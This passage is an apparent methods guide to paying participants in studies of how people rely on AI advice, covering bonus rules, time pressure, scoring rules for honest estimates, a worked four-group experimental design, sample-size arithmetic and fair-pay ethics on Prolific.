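Kaur and colleagues propose a framework for designing incentives that starts with the behaviour researchers want to encourage. They apply it to a published study of trip planning that paid participants £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. The study's purpose was to see how people rely on AI when nobody steers them, so a larger bonus for being right when the AI was wrong would have distorted the results by discouraging blind copying. Such a bonus would suit a study of how to get people to check the AI's answers better.

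Researchers then set the base pay, considering the time and skill the task requires, the minimum wage, and what similar studies paid. A pilot can show whether participants find the pay fair. Kaur and colleagues suggest paying more for harder tasks, since people may otherwise be less motivated and do worse on them, but they acknowledge that unequal pay within a study can seem unfair.

If base pay alone won't encourage the right behaviour, researchers can add a bonus for performance or for completing an optional part of the study, or they can award one at random. Kaur and colleagues advise caution with random bonuses, because they can reward careless participants and discourage careful ones.

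A performance bonus requires a measure of performance, and accuracy is not always suitable. In a study of how people value an AI's decisions about hate speech, the researchers did not want to reward particular answers. For this case, Kaur and colleagues suggest paying a bonus to participants who pass a comprehension test on the instructions.

The last decision is how to turn performance into pay. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone who was more than 65% accurate. If an AI is right on 80% of the questions, participants can win that bonus by accepting every answer, so checking earns them nothing extra. Another study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, so each AI mistake a participant caught was worth 7 cents.

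Kaur and colleagues recommend asking participants afterwards whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them. Their reporting template covers the purpose of the incentives, the base rate and the reason for it, the maximum bonus, the measure and payment rule, and the average and median amounts participants earned.

Nobody has yet shown that studies designed this way produce more reliable results. Kaur and colleagues applied the framework to two published studies but did not rerun them. Macsim (2026), in *The Wizard of Incentive*, built a tool that guides researchers through similar decisions and tried it with ten people. They produced 20 payment designs, 11 of which combined a bonus with a penalty. The penalties ranged from 0.1% to 400% of the bonus. The tool prompted people to consider penalties, but they did not agree on how large a penalty should be.

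### Accuracy, speed and rank

The payment rule can determine whether checking an AI's answers is worthwhile for participants. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time. Accepting an answer takes 10 seconds, while checking it takes 40 seconds and always gives the correct answer.

| Payment rule | Earnings from accepting everything | Earnings from checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents per correct answer, 30 questions | $2.10 | $3.00 |
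| 5 cents per answer, right or wrong, for 20 minutes | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| 10 cents per correct answer, for 20 minutes | $8.40 | $3.00 |

Paying participants 10 cents per correct answer encourages them to check the AI's answers when everyone has the same number of questions. With a time limit and unlimited questions, the same payment rewards speed, because people who copy the AI's answers get through four times as many questions.

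Experiments on time pressure suggest how rewarding speed might affect people's use of AI advice, although they changed the time available, not the pay. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for fictional aliens. In an experiment with 316 participants, those who worked against on-screen timers followed more of the AI's wrong or second-best advice when the advice appeared before they had answered. An earlier experiment, in which the same people worked both with and without timers, found no clear increase.

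Professionals also rely on AI more when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and they gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. A study that only counted errors would have missed this difference in size.

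Paying by rank can distort what people say about an AI as well as what they do. Suppose two participants estimate how likely an AI's answer is to be right, and the better estimate wins a prize. One believes the chance is 80% and expects her rival to say 90%. By her own estimate, she has a 20% chance of winning if she answers honestly, because she wins only when the AI is wrong, but an 80% chance if she says 95%, because she then wins whenever the AI is right. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same probabilities to show why forecasters who compete for a prize exaggerate.

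Researchers can avoid this by paying each person for the accuracy of her own estimate. For example, they could pay $1 × [1 − (y − x)²], where y is her estimate as a proportion and x is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who correctly believes the AI has an 80% chance of being right would earn 84 cents on average by reporting 80%, and about 82 cents by reporting 95%. Witkowski and colleagues also devised a lottery that keeps a single prize but gives each person the best chance of winning if she answers honestly. However, Prolific's *Can researchers offer gift cards or vouchers as payment?* rules out lotteries on that platform, which hosts many of these studies.

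### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to compare how pay, accountability and interest affect reliance on an AI that answers factual questions. Each participant answers 20 yes-or-no questions on one topic, such as nutrition or home heating. The AI answers 14 correctly and six incorrectly, and participants know it is right about 70% of the time. For each question, they can open a document that settles it. Looking up answers is one of the behaviours the researchers want to measure, although it counted as cheating in the betting experiment.

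The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | Payment | Reason to care |
|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $10.80 | Nothing added |
| Accuracy pay | $4 plus 40 cents per correct answer | Money |
| Review | $10.80 | A named researcher will ask how they reached their answers |
| Chosen topic | $10.80 | They pick one of four topics |

Hullman and colleagues advise simulating a design before running it. Even a rough calculation can show whether the bonus makes checking worthwhile. In the accuracy group, copying every answer earns a bonus of $5.60, and checking every answer earns $8. If checking takes ten extra minutes, the additional $2.40 works out to $14.40 an hour. With a bonus of 20 cents per answer, checking would pay only $7.20 an hour, and participants might do better to copy everything and move on to another study.

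The fixed payment of $10.80 is based on an assumed average of 17 correct answers in a pilot of the accuracy condition. Average pay should then be about the same in every group, so that the researchers do not confuse the effect of paying for accuracy with the effect of paying more.

People in the review group hear about the interview before they start, and the reviewer reveals no opinion of the AI. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions suggest that both measures encourage careful thought. The other groups spend the same time on a questionnaire.

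The group that chooses its own topics needs more care, because people who pick nutrition see different advice from people who pick heating. The researchers can match each person in this group with one person in each other group and assign those people the same topic. Every group then sees the same questions and AI answers.

### What to measure

The researchers ask about trust once after participants learn how they will be paid or reviewed but before they see any advice, and again at the end. A difference between groups in the first answers would be an effect of motivation itself, but one that appears only at the end could arise because people who checked more found more of the AI's mistakes.

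They also record which documents people open, since neither stated trust nor time spent is a good substitute for that record. In *Raising the Stakes*, median trust was 3.38 at both low and raised stakes, but people with more at stake took longer over AI-assisted decisions. At low stakes, taking longer was associated with rejecting more wrong advice, but this association largely disappeared at raised stakes.

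Studies need to report reliance on right advice separately from reliance on wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI, but much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and overall accuracy barely changed. In the worked design, combining the measures would help show what effect a motive had.

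| Likely explanation | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Documents opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful checking | Less | About the same or more | More |
| General reluctance to follow the AI | Less | Less | About the same |
| Hurrying | More | About the same or more | Fewer |

In some studies, participants answer before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers can then count how often people end up right after first disagreeing with the AI, a measure used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). But this also forces everyone to do some of the work, and the worked design is meant to show whether they choose to. A small extra group without the AI could show how often people reach the same wrong answers unaided.

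The design would still not meet Miller's requirement that researchers vary how trustworthy the machine is. Researchers could meet it by giving half of each group a more accurate AI, but they would need a larger sample.

### How many participants?

Suppose people on flat pay follow wrong advice 40% of the time, and researchers want to detect a fall to 30% in another group. If each person made one decision, the study would need about 356 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. Many of the experiments described earlier had fewer than 60 people per group.

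Having each person respond to six wrong answers helps, but not sixfold, because someone who follows one wrong answer is more likely to follow the next. If a person's responses have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the number needed per group is

356 × (1 + 5 × 0.3) ÷ 6 ≈ 149

If the correlation were 1, the extra questions would add nothing and the researchers would still need 356. They also plan to compare each of three groups with the flat-pay group, and three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a false result by chance. A standard correction raises the number from 149 to about 198 per group, or 792 people in total. At $10.80 each, the study would cost about $8,600 before platform fees. It could detect a difference in stated trust of about a third of a standard deviation, but would probably miss anything much smaller.

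### Fair pay and honest promises

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least £6 or $8 an hour and recommends £9 or $12. It calculates the rate from the median completion time, so motivating participants to work more slowly also lowers their hourly pay. Low pay can also affect a study's results. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo suggesting that poorly paid studies attract a narrower range of people, and that researchers can avoid this by paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 an hour for half-hour studies.

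High pay has drawbacks too. Prolific warns that particularly large rewards may make people feel forced to take part, especially if they are poor, and that performance bonuses can cause anxiety and cheating. If the worked design takes 20 minutes, it pays about $32 an hour, which is what it takes to make accuracy worth the effort. Paying for accuracy also gives participants a reason to consult another AI system, which a record of opened documents would not reveal. The researchers should advertise the study to everyone in the same words and assign groups only after people have joined. Otherwise, the bonus might attract a different kind of participant.

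Some researchers make the stakes seem higher than they are. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that promised a $2 bonus to at least the top half of participants and then paid it to everyone. The promise was literally true and nobody lost money, but it worked only because people believed they might miss out. If crowd workers learn that everybody gets the bonus, they may stop believing such promises, and the incentives in later studies would then be weaker than researchers think. Promising an interview that never happens carries the same risk. The review group should therefore get the interviews it was promised, even though five minutes each for 198 people would take more than 16 hours.

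### Limits on losses

Threatening participants with a loss may motivate them more than offering an equal gain, but it can leave them underpaid. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of the flight-booking study in which participants start with $10, make 20 decisions, and lose 50 cents for each wrong one. Someone who accepts all the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time keeps $8, while someone who gets every decision wrong keeps nothing. Researchers can prevent this by guaranteeing fair base pay and taking losses only from a separate bonus.

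Kaur and colleagues discourage punitive penalties and excessively large bonuses because both can put participants under pressure. Within these limits, an experiment cannot ethically recreate the prospect of losing a job or a house. To study motives that strong, researchers have to find people who already face the risk and make sure taking part does not increase it.

### Can researchers randomly assign interest?

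The worked design randomly assigns who gets to choose a topic, but having a choice doesn't guarantee interest. Someone offered four dull topics will pick the least dull, and people may try harder just because they had a choice. If everyone ranks the topics beforehand, the researchers can randomly give some people their favourite and others their least favourite, without letting either group choose. This separates the effect of liking a topic from the effect of choosing it. A short quiz before the task would show how much of the difference between the groups prior knowledge might explain.

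Kaur and colleagues leave intrinsic motivation outside their framework, but researchers can randomly assign whether the answers are useful to participants. For example, they could recruit people who are about to replace their heating, then ask half about their own kind of house and half about another kind. Both groups would have similar knowledge, but only one would need the answers. The researchers would have to correct all of the AI's mistakes before any participant bought a new heating system.
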